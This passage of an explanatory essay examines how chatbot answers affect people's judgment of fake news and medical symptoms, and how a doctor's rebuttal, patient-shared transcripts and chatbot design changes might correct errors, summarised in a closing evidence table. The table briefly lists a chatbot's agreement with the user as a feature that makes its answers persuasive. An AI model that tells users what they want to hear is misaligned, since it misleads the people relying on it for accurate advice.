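The larger decline came from fabricated items, while accuracy on real news hardly changed. These results don't show that AI use permanently damaged people's judgment by 15 points, because at the start of the last session, before people had used the AI that day, the drop was less than half as large and could be due to chance. Even the 15-point decline may have another cause, since people may have been tired or bored by the end of each session, especially the third, and no comparison group judged the headlines without ever using the AI.

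A rough calculation shows what is at stake if the AI did cause it. Suppose a person uses AI for a share *s* of all judgments, gaining 21.3 points on those and losing 15.3 points on the others. The average change is then

21.3*s* − 15.3(1 − *s*),

which is positive only if *s* is greater than 15.3 / 36.6, or about 0.42. This person would have to use the AI for more than two judgments in five to come out ahead. If the true loss is 6.8 points, the threshold falls to about one in four.

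An AI that asks questions might avoid the trade-off. Rani and colleagues cite earlier research in which people reported going along with an AI that told them things, instead of asking, because it sounded knowledgeable. In their own data, guiding questions correlated with better unaided detection of fakes before the AI's help (*r* = 0.46), while giving away the answer at the start correlated with worse detection (*r* = −0.31). During the AI's help, guiding questions correlated with slightly lower accuracy (*r* = −0.18).

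These correlations do not show that questions teach people to judge. The chatbot argued with people who had the wrong answer and reinforced those who had the right one, so it may have asked more questions of people who were already doing well. To test whether questions help, researchers would need to assign some people to a chatbot that asks questions and others to one that gives answers, then measure their unaided accuracy weeks later.

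How much the skill matters depends on the subject. People see new headlines every day and can't ask an expert about each one, so a method that corrects one headline but weakens their judgment could do more harm than good. The patient only needs to know when to take a symptom like chest pain to a doctor, not how to diagnose it, and a chatbot could tell her when to go.

### What the doctor can do with the chatbot's answer

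The best evidence on how an expert should correct an AI comes from experiments that did not include a human expert. The correction that worked in Costello and colleagues' study answered specific false claims, and the one that worked in Johnson and Seifert's study supplied another cause. Together, the studies suggest that a doctor should find out what the chatbot claimed, respond to the claims that matter and offer another explanation that covers the same facts.

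The patient's doctor might put it like this:

"Reflux can burn like this after a heavy meal, so I see why the chatbot suggested it. It said your full stomach caused the burning on the stairs too, which is possible. But it didn't mention that narrowed arteries can leave the heart short of blood when you climb, and that can feel just like heartburn. I can't tell which it is from a description, so I want to test your heart first."

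This takes 76 words, one fewer than the debunking in Spearing and colleagues' experiment. Its advantages over that debunking are that it answers the chatbot's reply about the stairs, accepts what is true in the chatbot's explanation and gives the patient another cause to consider. It may work better, but that is a guess based on experiments with other subjects.

The doctor can say this only if she knows about the earlier conversation. TechTarget's *Can docs integrate AI chatbots into the patient-provider relationship?* cites a survey by Zocdoc, an appointment-booking company, in which 39% of patients feared that their doctor would judge them for using AI, while 77% of doctors felt positive about patients using it. Douglas Spotts, a family doctor in Pennsylvania, asks patients what they have looked at online or heard from influencers or AI, and makes clear that it is fine to gather information.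 This is sensible practice advice, but he has not tested it against an ordinary appointment.

If the doctor and patient read the conversation together, the patient would not have to recall the chatbot's reasons, and they could both see what she had typed. If she had mentioned only the dinner at first, the doctor could explain how that shaped the answer without suggesting that she had been foolish to ask.

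A doctor could also have an AI read the transcript and draft a rebuttal. Costello and colleagues' results partly support this, but their chatbot gave people the rebuttal directly and could answer their objections. A doctor reading from a draft might do less well, and some patients think less of physicians who use AI.

The draft could mislead the doctor too. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites research by Umerenkov and colleagues in which AI explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, although the explanations contained errors. But the paper also describes a trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved clinicians' diagnoses, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second.

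After the appointment, a developer could help by letting the patient add her doctor's correction to the chatbot. If she recorded that her doctor suspected a heart problem, the chatbot could take this into account the next time she asked about heartburn. A company that discovered a repeated error could also notify the people who had received it. Sen and Lee's chatbot corrected its own mistake effectively, but it did so within the same session, while everyone was still using it, and people who have stopped using a chatbot might never see a correction.

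Each feature that may give a chatbot an advantage over other sources has at least one possible countermeasure. In the table, "tested" means that researchers compared the design with an alternative, even if no expert correction followed.

| Chatbot feature | Counter-design | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent, confident prose | First-person doubt when an answer is likely to be wrong | Moderate. Tested on medical questions, but with doubt placed at random |
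| Explanation in place of links | Links to good sources beside the answer | Moderate. Tested, but most people never clicked |
| Explanation that seems to cover everything | A replacement explanation from the expert | Moderate. Tested with invented news stories, not with chatbot answers |
| Many claims | A rebuttal that answers the false claims one by one | Strong for a chatbot with the transcript. Untested for a doctor |
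| Fit to the person's question | The doctor reads the conversation with the patient | Weak. Practice advice |
| Replies to objections | The chatbot asks for the user's own judgment or doubts | Mixed. Forcing worked in some tests and failed in others, and questioning did no better than writing alone |
| Agreement with the user | A chatbot that questions the user's view | Moderate. Tested, and it made attitudes less extreme, but people saw it as biased |
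| Availability at any hour | Reminders of the doctor's correction, or a chatbot that takes it into account | Indirect. Short prompts made fact-checks last longer |
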